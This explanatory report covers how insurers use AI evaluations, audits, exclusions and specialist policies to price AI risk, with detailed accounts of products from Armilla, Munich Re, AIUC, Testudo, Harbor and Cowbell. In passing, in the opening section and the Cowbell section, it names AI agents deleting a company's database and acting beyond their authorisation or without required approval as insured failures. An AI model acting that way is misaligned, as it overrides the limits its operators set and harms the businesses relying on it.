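# How insurers use AI evaluations, audits and certification standards to price AI risk

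## How insurers price a risk, and why AI is hard for them

AI insurance covers losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as when a chatbot gives a customer false information or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deletes a company's database. Some of this cover comes from new policies that name AI, but far more comes from ordinary business policies whose authors never considered it. Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, and they have few for AI. Some have therefore begun to base prices on technical tests of the system, audits of the firm that runs it, and certification against published standards. Much of the writing on this practice comes from firms that sell the insurance, tests or certificates, which affects how much readers can rely on it.

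### From application to claim

Suppose a software company with two hundred staff wants technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a client sues because the company's product failed. The company's broker sends insurers an application listing its revenue, products, contracts and past claims. At each insurer, an underwriter decides whether to insure the company, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting. An offer includes a premium, which is the price of the policy, usually for one year, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, say $5 million. It also includes exclusions, which are clauses that remove particular kinds of loss from coverage.

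The underwriter does not have to work for the insurer that bears the risk. A managing general agent (MGA) is a firm that underwrites and sells policies with an insurer's capital. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, calls an MGA with delegated authority a coverholder.

An underwriter starts pricing a policy by looking at what similar companies have cost to insure. Claim frequency is how often insured losses occur, and severity is how much each one costs. If 1,000 comparable companies produce 20 claims in a year, at an average of $150,000, the claims total $3 million, or $3,000 per company. The insurer charges more than that to cover staff, commissions and the cost of its capital. If it charges $5,000 per company, it earns $5 million in premiums, and its loss ratio (claims paid and reserved as a share of premiums earned) is 60 percent. If the ratio rises above 100 percent, the insurer will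 probably raise its prices, narrow its terms or stop selling the product.

Suppose a client sues a software company seven months into its policy. The company notifies the insurer, a claims handler checks the facts against the policy wording, and the insurer pays for the defence and any settlement up to the limit. The insurer then adds the claim to the data it uses to price later policies. Pricing from past claims works as long as software companies fail in much the same ways, and about as often, from one year to the next.

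Even with a long record, an insurer doesn't know everything a buyer knows about its own business. An insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones has to charge them all close to the average price. The careful ones find this expensive and some leave, while the careless ones get a bargain. This tendency of worse risks to buy more insurance is called adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a company takes less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers ask questions, inspect premises and make policyholders pay the first part of each loss largely to limit these two problems.

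### Why past claims are a poor guide to AI losses

Underwriters cannot confidently estimate either the frequency or the severity of AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists some of the best-known cases. Air Canada owed a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. A solar company is suing Google for $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS treats all four as failures in which a system confidently produces false content, which is a stretch because Arup was the victim of criminals and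 Anthropic's case concerned copyright. Sorting the cases by type makes pricing even harder, since each type then has only one or two examples.

Lawsuits are more common. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted a 978 percent rise in cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, according to CSIS. But not every lawsuit leads to a paid claim, and a count growing this fast gives no stable average.

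The systems also change faster than the records accumulate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) has 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The report notes that the length of task an agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a client that keeps upgrading will end a one-year policy with agents capable of tasks eight times as long as at the start. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more losses, but the insurer will be covering a different system from the one it priced.

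An insurer that extrapolates from old data can overestimate how many losses a given amount of AI use will cause and underestimate how large they will be. AIUC estimated from public incident databases, lawsuits and company disclosures that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over those two years. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from invented refund policies to wrongful-death suits. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC's incident index mixes near-misses with actual harm and rests on three annual points, so the 80 percent is a rough indication at best.

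AI is also hard to price because one model can have many uses. An ordinary payroll program does one job, so claims against one such program are some guide to the next. Developers can build a coding agent and a financial-advice agent on the same general-purpose model, and the first may destroy a codebase while the second may prompt regulatory action. The risks of two agents that do the same job can differ nearly as much if only one has output filters and a person who checks its work. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically, although the models were of similar capability and age, and the difference was attributed mostly to safeguards. An average over "companies that use AI" would hide these differences. It would also miss accumulation risk, the chance that one faulty model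 produces claims from many policyholders at once.

### Silent cover, affirmative cover and exclusions

Insurers may have to cover AI losses they never priced, because some older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. This is called silent AI cover. For example, a malpractice policy may still pay when a doctor relies on an AI tool and harms a patient (Insurance Business, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). The law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy could cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy could cover an AI product that failed. Affirmative AI cover, which names AI failures as an insured cause of loss, is available on a small scale. CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, from sellers that include AIUC and Armilla, a managing general agent backed by Lloyd's syndicates.

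The figure usually cited for this imbalance is that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is silent. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) and much of the trade press credited it to AIUC's July report, but Trout and colleagues took it from Aon, a large insurance broker, and applied it to AI agents as of March 2026. Exposure that nobody has priced is hard to measure, so the figure probably supports no claim more precise than "nearly all". Both firms also have a commercial interest, since AIUC sells the certificates and policies that would replace silent cover and Aon makes money by arranging insurance.

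Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as a campaign to sell new AI products, PYMNTS reports, citing a *Financial Times* article. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses cannot adopt AI until someone has quantified and managed the risk. Two insurance-law scholars, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that silent policies already cover AI liability, and they expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny business to a $16.6 billion one in the United States. A silent policy can even be better for the policyholder, as long as the insurer doesn't change the wording. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that many older policies promise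 broad cover with no AI exclusion, whereas some affirmative products insure only a declared model used for its declared purpose.

Insurers now have standard wording for excluding some generative AI harms from business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data firm Verisk, writes the standard forms used in much American business insurance. Effective January 2026, it offered insurers three optional endorsements, or add-on clauses, for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy for harm to outsiders. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (harms such as defamation) when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising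 injury. Insurance Journal reports that CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products sold and work completed.

How much an AI exclusion removes from coverage depends heavily on how it defines AI. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That would include most office software with a built-in assistant. Definitions in the filed exclusions also don't distinguish between a company's own AI tools and services it buys, as speakers at an industry presentation noted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026).

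Individual insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley proposed what the trade calls an "absolute" exclusion, for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. On CSIS's reading, a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff's lawyer merely mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Hamilton Insurance Group has used almost equally broad language, excluding claims "in any way involving" generative AI, as quoted by the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

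It is hard to establish how far the exclusions have spread. The lawyers in Bloomberg Law cite 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That number seems to come from a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, which Rosanes describes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. In that article, however, 2,369 is the number of records already in force, out of 4,078 state-level records that Trades Coverage found in 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 31. Either way, an insurer that files the same form in forty states is probably counted forty times. CSIS counts a little over 60 insurance groups behind the filings, and cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests.

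Insurers also don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, one of the large insurers on the list, says it adopts ISO's forms automatically, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, but it has also said it has no current plans to use this one. The lawyers in Bloomberg Law call the rollout "limited" so far. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to go on to use the exclusions they have filed. Brokers are pushing back. Marsh, the largest, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere, though it accepted that AI agents raise new problems. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents.

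### What insurers cannot see

A lack of claims data need not by itself deter insurers, who have covered new technologies before. According to CSIS, the deeper problem is that an insurer cannot see which models a client runs or for what purposes, how the client governs them, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. The insurer therefore cannot tell good risks from bad ones before the sale or notice when a client grows careless afterwards. This leaves adverse selection and moral hazard unchecked, and the easy response is to exclude AI risks from coverage.

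There is reasonably good evidence that AI is hard for insurers to price, and some of it comes from insurers. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants and concluded that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". It wrote that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it during underwriting. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, and judged that it failed three. CSIS lists the three inconsistently, naming loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, but both lists include information asymmetry.

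The CSIS study's stronger claim is that every other failure becomes easier to repair once insurers can see what AI their clients run. This holds for frequency and severity, because insurers could then at least sort their losses into sensible groups. It is much less convincing for accumulation risk, because an insurer could know exactly which model each client uses and still face a thousand claims on the day that model fails. CSIS itself proposes a federal backstop for such losses. Clients may not know enough about their own AI either, since a company that rents its model from a foundation model provider (a company whose general AI model other firms build their products on) cannot inspect it. CSIS's preferred remedy is for governments to license independent organisations that verify AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the study.

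Verification is attractive even without that particular scheme. An audit can establish whether the controls listed on an application form exist. A performance evaluation, which tests how often a particular system fails under the conditions expected in use, can supply some of the information missing from claims records. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in setting prices. Some insurers already do something similar. Specialist AI policies are often based on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times.

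Suppose a tester puts 10,000 realistic refund questions to an airline's chatbot and counts 30 wrong answers. The insurer now has an error rate of 0.3 percent for the chatbot with its present safeguards, without waiting years for customers to sue. It still has to estimate how many wrong answers will lead to claims and what each claim will cost. It also has to trust that the tester's questions resemble the ones customers will ask.

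## What AI warranties and AI liability policies cover

Insurers that explicitly cover AI failures sell two main products. A performance warranty is an insured promise to pay if the claimant shows that an AI system fell below a stated level of performance, such as 95 percent of answers correct. An AI liability policy usually pays only after a customer or another outsider claims that the system harmed them.

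### How the two products pay

A warranty is normally a promise from the company that sells the AI system. Barker, for example, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral, and it promises lenders that it will pay the difference if a valuation is wrong. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that also sells some insurance directly, pays what Barker owes under that promise. The lenders deal only with Barker, but they can rely on its promise more because a large reinsurer backs it.

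A warranty pays the customer without a lawsuit if the chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss" (Weldon, 2025). In the same article, *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners says that a customer would typically have to sue the technology provider to reach its errors-and-omissions cover.

A liability policy covers lawyers' fees, settlements and court awards. Companies that use AI may need one because their suppliers limit what they owe. In Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026), Jesús Santos, co-founder of the AI insurance seller Harbor, says that outside developers of AI agents commonly cap their liability at the value of twelve months of the contract, though the cap depends on each contract. The company that uses the agent is left with the rest.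 Existing insurance may not help much either. A general technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities, according to a broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's products. The broker is quoted in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a *Financial Times* article that Armilla reposted.

Neither a warranty nor a liability policy helps a company whose own AI system loses it money without harming anyone else. A lender that builds its own model to approve loans has no vendor warranty, and nobody sues if the model approves too many bad loans. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for actuaries, list cover for such losses separately as "own-damage performance insurance". Munich Re's *aiSelf* describes a version that the insurer sells to companies using AI they built or bought.

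### A warranty claim, step by step

Armilla illustrates underperformance with a chatbot that at first gives correct information 95 percent of the time and later only 85 percent. The company used this example to explain its liability policy, but it also shows how a warranty claim could work. In the version that follows, every number except those two percentages is invented.

Suppose a vendor sells the chatbot to a bank. Before the warranty starts, a tester asks it 2,000 questions like the ones the bank's customers ask, and reviewers mark 1,900 of the answers correct, which is 95 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The questions have to be new to the system. If the chatbot's developers had tuned it on them, its score would be too high, and the insurer would be backing a level of accuracy that the chatbot never reached in use. The American Bar Association's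 *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* also uses new data in its example of a fraud detector that classifies 90 percent of "previously unseen" transactions correctly.

The vendor and the bank agree on a threshold of 92 percent, which leaves room for ordinary variation. Their contract also specifies who marks the answers. For each wrong answer beyond the 8 percent allowed, the vendor will pay $4, about what the bank spends to correct a mistake.

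Six months later the bank notices more complaints. The tester draws 2,000 recent questions from the chatbot's logs, and the reviewers mark 1,700 of the answers, or 85 percent, correct. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the chatbot is clearly below the threshold. It answers 100,000 questions a month and gets about 15,000 wrong. The contract allows 8,000 wrong answers, so the vendor owes $4 for each of the other 7,000, or $28,000 a month. If, according to the logs, the problem lasted three months, the vendor owes the bank $84,000. If the vendor's deductible is $10,000, the vendor bears that part of the loss and the insurer reimburses the remaining $74,000.

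The second test has to be large enough to show whether the chatbot's accuracy is below 92 percent. If the tester had checked only 40 answers and found 34 correct, the score would still be 85 percent, but with a margin of error of about 11 points. The insurer could reasonably reply that the chatbot's accuracy might still be above 92 percent.

The parties can also disagree about why accuracy fell. The Casualty Actuarial Society's slides distinguish two kinds of drift, meaning a change in a system's performance after testing. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the bank launches a new type of mortgage and customers ask about things the chatbot has rarely seen. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when the bank raises its overdraft fee and the chatbot keeps quoting the old one. If the tester reused the original 2,000 questions and answer key, the chatbot could still score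 95 percent while misleading customers. The contract therefore has to specify which questions count and whether the vendor still owes money when the bank's own changes caused the fall.

Even a carefully written accuracy warranty leaves many embarrassing failures uncovered. The courier company DPD disabled part of its chatbot after it swore at customers and insulted DPD, which would probably not have lowered the chatbot's accuracy score. If a warranty promises 95 percent accuracy, a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month can get 5,000 of them wrong without triggering a payment.

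### Armilla and Chaucer

Armilla, founded in Canada in 2020, joined the Lloyd's Lab, a programme that helps startups develop insurance products, in 2023. According to Lloyd's in *Armilla AI*, both the company's warranty and its liability insurance came out of that programme. Armilla also secured further capacity there from Lloyd's syndicates, the groups of investors whose capital pays claims. One of its backers was Chaucer, a specialty insurer owned by the Chinese reinsurer China Re. According to Insurance Journal, Chaucer worked with Armilla on the warranty first and sponsored its application to become a coverholder.

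Armilla sells the warranty to AI vendors under the name Armilla Guaranteed. The company says in *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* that it "funds the remedy if the AI misses a contractually defined threshold". It describes four unnamed buyers. One sold a contract-review tool to a client that doubted its reliability, another sold fraud detection built on a third party's AI, and a third sold a research chatbot to law firms and financial institutions. The fourth built an assistant for a large bank's financial advisers, and its warranty supported data security, including resistance to jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules). Resistance to jailbreaking is much harder to measure than accuracy because attackers invent new tricks after the test.

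Armilla and Chaucer added the liability policy on 30 April 2025, in response to demand for broader protection. It covers American companies for claims anywhere in the world and pays their legal costs and liabilities. Armilla (2025) described the trigger as the "underperformance of AI applications", which includes failure "to perform as intended", critical errors, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and inaccuracies that lead to damages.

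Armilla described a narrower trigger to the *Financial Times* two weeks later. The policy would pay only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, so a single mistake would not be enough. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss over the refund policy its chatbot invented if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. On this reading, a company could lose a lawsuit over one of the ordinary 5 percent of wrong answers and receive nothing. The insurer would also have a conflict of interest, because it would decide whether it had to pay.

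Armilla may since have widened the trigger. Beinsure describes the current policy as having an "all-risks framework", which normally means it covers everything it doesn't exclude. Armilla says on its *AI Insurance* web page that the policy responds to "errors, omissions, and unforeseen performance issues". Neither description makes clear whether a claim still requires a measured fall in performance.

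Before offering cover, Armilla tests a client's models for vulnerabilities and checks whether its risk management follows international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It does not cover mental health applications or anything related to medical diagnostics. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the *Financial Times* that Chaucer would also refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown. Organisations that pass the assessment can now each buy up to $25 million of liability cover through Armilla, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

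In February 2026 the two firms combined this policy with Chaucer's cyber and technology insurance in a package called Vanguard AI. According to Armilla (2026), Chaucer's policy covers ransomware, system outages and failed technology services, with a limit of $10 million, while Armilla's policy covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents "where no cyber event has occurred", with a separate limit of $25 million or more. Separating the coverage also protects Chaucer, whose head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, said that the danger for cyber insurers is AI exposure that distorts "coverage lines it was never priced for".

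Losses that involve both policies are harder to divide. Suppose a hacker breaks into a retailer's systems, steals customer records, and alters the documents its chatbot relies on, so the chatbot promises refunds the retailer never offered. Chaucer's policy should cover the stolen records. The false promises look like AI failures, but a cyber event caused them. The package's preset rules allocate such claims "by harm", which might put the refunds under Armilla's policy, but neither firm explained the rules in detail when it announced the product.

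As a managing general agent, Armilla carries little or none of this risk itself. Other firms supply the money for claims:

- For the warranty, the AI vendor owes its customer compensation, and insurers including Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re stand behind the vendor.
- For the liability policy, the original insurers were Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters. Chaucer led the binder, the agreement that lets Armilla issue policies on their behalf. Armilla now also lists Axis Capital and Convex as backers.
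- Under Vanguard AI, Chaucer provides the cyber and technology cover, and Armilla issues the AI policy as a Lloyd's coverholder.

The firms have not said what share of each claim each insurer pays or how much of it they pass on to their own reinsurers.

### Munich Re and Mosaic

Munich Re offers cover for AI model errors with limits of up to $50 million, a spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* (reprinted in Hindustan Times). The company's *aiSure* page lists three kinds of cover. Vendors can insure what they owe under performance warranties, companies that use AI can insure their own financial losses, and both can insure against AI liability. Michael von Gablenz, the firm's head of AI insurance, told Newsmax that the reason to buy cover is that AI systems are statistical models, and no technical method can fully remove their errors.

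Vendors can now get part of this cover through another insurer, Mosaic, which is based in Bermuda. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that Mosaic underwrites and markets a policy of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars that uses Munich Re's aiSure platform to evaluate AI risks. The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed beforehand, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Another Royal Gazette article, *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, calls the triggers "parametric-style". Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as wind speed in a storm policy, reaches a set level. This should make claims quicker to settle, but it makes payouts depend heavily on how the measurement is done. Neither insurer has said publicly how many test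 cases it requires or how it chooses them.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice technology, announced insurance for its voice agents in February 2026. It first had to earn a certificate under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. The process involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, in which testers try to make a system fail, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). AIUC cites an agent giving a customer incorrect information as an example of a risk that companies can now insure.

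AIUC did not name the insurers, the limit or the premium. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, but ElevenLabs may have bought less. It is also unclear whom the policy protects. The announcement says that ElevenLabs rolled out the policy, but also that insurers can now underwrite the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. This matters because those customers run more than three million agents, each presumably with its own instructions and data, and a test of the underlying platform can't cover every variation.

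AIUC's claim that companies can now insure AI agents "just like any other employee" is somewhat overstated. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax about a commercial property company that wanted to insure its AI agent as a member of staff but had to buy a special policy.

### Testudo

Testudo, also a Lloyd's coverholder, sells American companies cover for lawsuits over what their generative AI produces. Its policy pays legal costs and damages that ordinary general liability insurance might not, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. In effect, it fills the gap left by the Verisk exclusions. The limit was $8.5 million at launch, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*, and rose to $9.25 million when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the product.

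Testudo relies mainly on court records, whereas Armilla and AIUC rely on tests. Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025) describes a database Testudo was developing in a later cohort of the Lloyd's Lab, which covers lawsuits, regulatory action and incidents involving companies' use of AI. Such a database can show which uses of AI attract lawsuits and what plaintiffs allege, but not whether a particular applicant's chatbot is better or worse than its competitors'. Testudo may test systems too, but it has not publicised any tests that applicants must pass.

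### Harbor

Harbor launched in October 2026 with $10 million from investors and targets banks, insurers and other regulated companies in the United States, Europe and Latin America. It combines insurance with software that monitors a client's AI agents and blocks actions that break the client's rules. Santos gave Exame the example of a bank that requires human approval for refunds above $5,000. If an agent tries to refund $7,200, Harbor's software stops the payment and sends the case to a person.

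Harbor asks for two sets of information before it prices a policy. One describes the agent's model, tools, data and permissions, and the other records the agent's past decisions. From a list of 45 risks, Harbor picks those that apply, then estimates how often each failure occurs and what it would cost. It measures the agent again after every change, and the price follows. The policy covers six kinds of failure:

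- hallucinations and wrong answers
- incorrect or unauthorised actions
- bias and discrimination
- breaches of contracts and service levels
- data leaks
- intellectual property violations and defamation

The policy can cover the client's own losses as well as claims by outsiders, depending on what the client buys. Santos says it still pays if Harbor's controls fail, because insurance has to pay "when prevention fails" (the interview is in Portuguese).

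Harbor sets the price and terms, and partner insurers carry the financial risk. Exame's interview doesn't name those insurers or give the limits, deductibles, exclusions or prices. Santos said Harbor was in talks with three of Latin America's five largest banks, but he did not confirm how many paying customers it has in the region.

### Cowbell

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf. From 1 January 2027, it will sell them cover for an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an incident occurs when an AI tool goes beyond what it was authorised to do, "acts without required approval", exposes data it shouldn't, gives inaccurate or unsafe output, or "fails to operate within established controls". An incident can also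 involve manipulation by an attacker, drift or algorithmic discrimination. The policyholder apparently doesn't have to show that the tool once performed better.

Cowbell's cover includes losses that have no equivalent in older policies. It may pay the charges if an agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a large bill for AI usage, or if criminals use stolen credentials to run AI systems at the policyholder's expense, which is known as "LLMjacking". It may also pay to correct wrong output and to replace money that an agent sent to the wrong place and the business can't recover.

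Cowbell uses three scores to underwrite AI liability cover for small firms. They rate how well the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Businesses that use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can connect those services to Cowbell's system. These checks are much lighter than running thousands of simulated attacks, and probably the only kind that a small firm's premium could pay for. HSB, owned by Munich Re, already sells small and midsize businesses cover for lawsuits over their use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*.

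Cowbell's new policy is separate from Prime One, its cyber insurance for companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. Prime One includes some AI cover, with a limit of up to $10 million, and Chaucer insures it, according to Cowbell (2026). Chaucer therefore has money at risk under both Armilla's policies and Prime One, so a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims under both.

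### How the triggers differ

In one of Cowbell's examples, an AI bookkeeping agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review, and the clients face penalties and sue the bookkeeping firm. Suppose the agent filed 1,000 returns and got 970 right. Cowbell would presumably call this an AI Incident and might pay for the lawsuits and the corrections. A warranty with a 95 percent accuracy threshold would pay nothing, although thirty clients were harmed. Armilla's liability policy, on the narrow reading of its trigger, would pay only if the agent had previously done better. Testudo might pay for the lawsuits if tax returns count as AI-generated output, but its advertised cover doesn't mention the firm's own refiling costs.

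| Product | Buyer | Trigger | Highest advertised limit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla warranty | AI vendors | System misses a contractual threshold | None found | Independent verification of performance |
| Armilla liability | Companies that sell or use AI | Outsider's claim after AI underperforms | $25 million | Vulnerability tests and review of risk management |
| Munich Re aiSure | AI vendors and users | Varies; a missed accuracy target in Mosaic's version | $50 million ($15 million through Mosaic) | Evaluation of the AI; method not public |
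| ElevenLabs policy | ElevenLabs, perhaps also its customers | Agent errors, such as incorrect information | None found for this policy | AIUC-1 certificate |
| Testudo | US companies that use generative AI | Outsider's claim over AI output | $9.25 million | Litigation data; no public test requirement |
| Harbor | Banks, insurers and other regulated firms | Six kinds of agent failure | None found | Tests and decision logs, repeated after changes |
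| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US firms | "AI Incident" | None found | Scores for monitoring, authority and controls |

### Limits, wordings and paid claims

Even the largest of these limits is small compared with the losses big AI companies could face. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was thirty times the $50 million that Munich Re offers. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some buy smaller policies anyway to reassure regulators and investors that an outside party has assessed the risk and accepted part of it. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, a forecast that suits AIUC's business.

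Buyers can learn little about these products before they ask for a quote. No full policy wording for any of the seven appears to be public, and the trigger language quoted above comes from announcements, websites and press reports. Part of the reason is how insurers sell the products. Cowbell will offer its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning through an insurer without a licence in the buyer's state. State regulators generally don't review such an insurer's wording or prices, and state guarantee funds generally don't pay its claims if it goes bankrupt. Most of the firms have not published a premium or even a typical range, and the others have disclosed only the factors that affect the price.

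None of the firms appears to have announced a paid claim. Armilla has sold liability cover since April 2025 and the warranty for longer, so it may well have paid some claims. Insurers often keep claims confidential. Until one of these firms publishes a claim or a dispute reaches court, buyers will have only the sellers' descriptions of when these policies pay.

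## AI questions in professional liability, directors' and cyber insurance applications

Most companies will never apply for one of these specialist policies. Insurers assess their AI risk through a few extra questions on the application for insurance they already buy, which a manager usually fills in and signs once a year.

Early applications asked little about AI. Philadelphia Indemnity, an American insurer, asked what share of an applicant's revenue came from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether the company used generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, which seems to date from 2024. An underwriter can use the first answer to judge whether the company sells AI that could fail its clients, and the second to judge whether it might face copyright and advertising claims. By April 2026, Westfield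 Specialty was asking which models a client uses, how it decided to use them, and what checks keep the results accurate, its head of cyber and professional liability said in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*.

### Professional liability

Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims that a firm's work or advice was faulty. Americans often call it errors and omissions insurance, and the British call it professional indemnity.

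The clearest examples of faulty work involving AI come from lawyers. One at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, submitted a court filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. The article also cites the researcher Damien Charlotin, who has tracked more than 370 court decisions on such incidents since June 2023. Clients have also begun to make claims, according to a survey by the broker EPIC, covered in Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (2026).

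Insurers have responded with questions about supervision. The owner of one English law firm told the Law Gazette that the renewal form had a startling number of questions about AI. The insurer asked about the firm's policies, its risk plans and "what staff were doing with it", and the owner wasn't sure they had the right answers.

Asking whether a person reviews AI output helps an underwriter estimate how likely a law firm is to send out invented citations, and the answer also bears on whether the policy would cover the resulting claim. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), an insurer may argue that a lawyer who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service". According to a specialist quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*,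 most law firm policies have no express AI exclusion, and underwriters say they will cover AI-related claims when firms use AI appropriately. But he thinks a brief with six fictitious cases and no adequate verification might not be covered. A firm that says on its application that nobody checks AI output may therefore be describing work its insurer would refuse to cover.

Professional liability claims can also arrive long after the mistake, as the law firm Browne Jacobson points out in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. Policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the work was done earlier. An insurer that takes on an architect in 2028 could therefore pay a claim over a drawing that an AI tool got wrong in 2026, unless the policy excludes work done before a certain date. An application that asks only about current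 AI use would not reveal that earlier risk.

### Directors and officers

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders, regulators or others accuse a company's leaders of mismanaging it or misleading investors. Its underwriters care more about what the company said about its chatbot, and what the board did when the chatbot failed, than about whether the chatbot gives wrong answers.

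In an "AI washing" suit, shareholders allege that executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do. *Companies seek to reduce AI-related D&O liability* (Sine, 2026) reports that executives are eager to show they are ready for AI, and that shareholders' lawyers are paying attention to their claims. Lawrence Fine of the broker WTW calls such suits a familiar pattern of litigation around an unfamiliar technology (Davis, *AI oversight creates fresh governance pressure for directors and officers*). An underwriter can check for this problem by comparing a company's public statements with its inventory of AI systems. If a lender tells investors that AI makes its credit decisions, but its inventory lists only a tool that summarises emails, shareholders might have grounds to sue.

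Directors can also be sued for failing to supervise. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Red Flags Everywhere!* that liability often depends on what directors did once problems surfaced, and advises boards to record in their minutes that they discussed AI, asked questions and directed action. An underwriter who asks how often the board receives reports on AI and requests the minutes is therefore checking for evidence that would help defend the directors.

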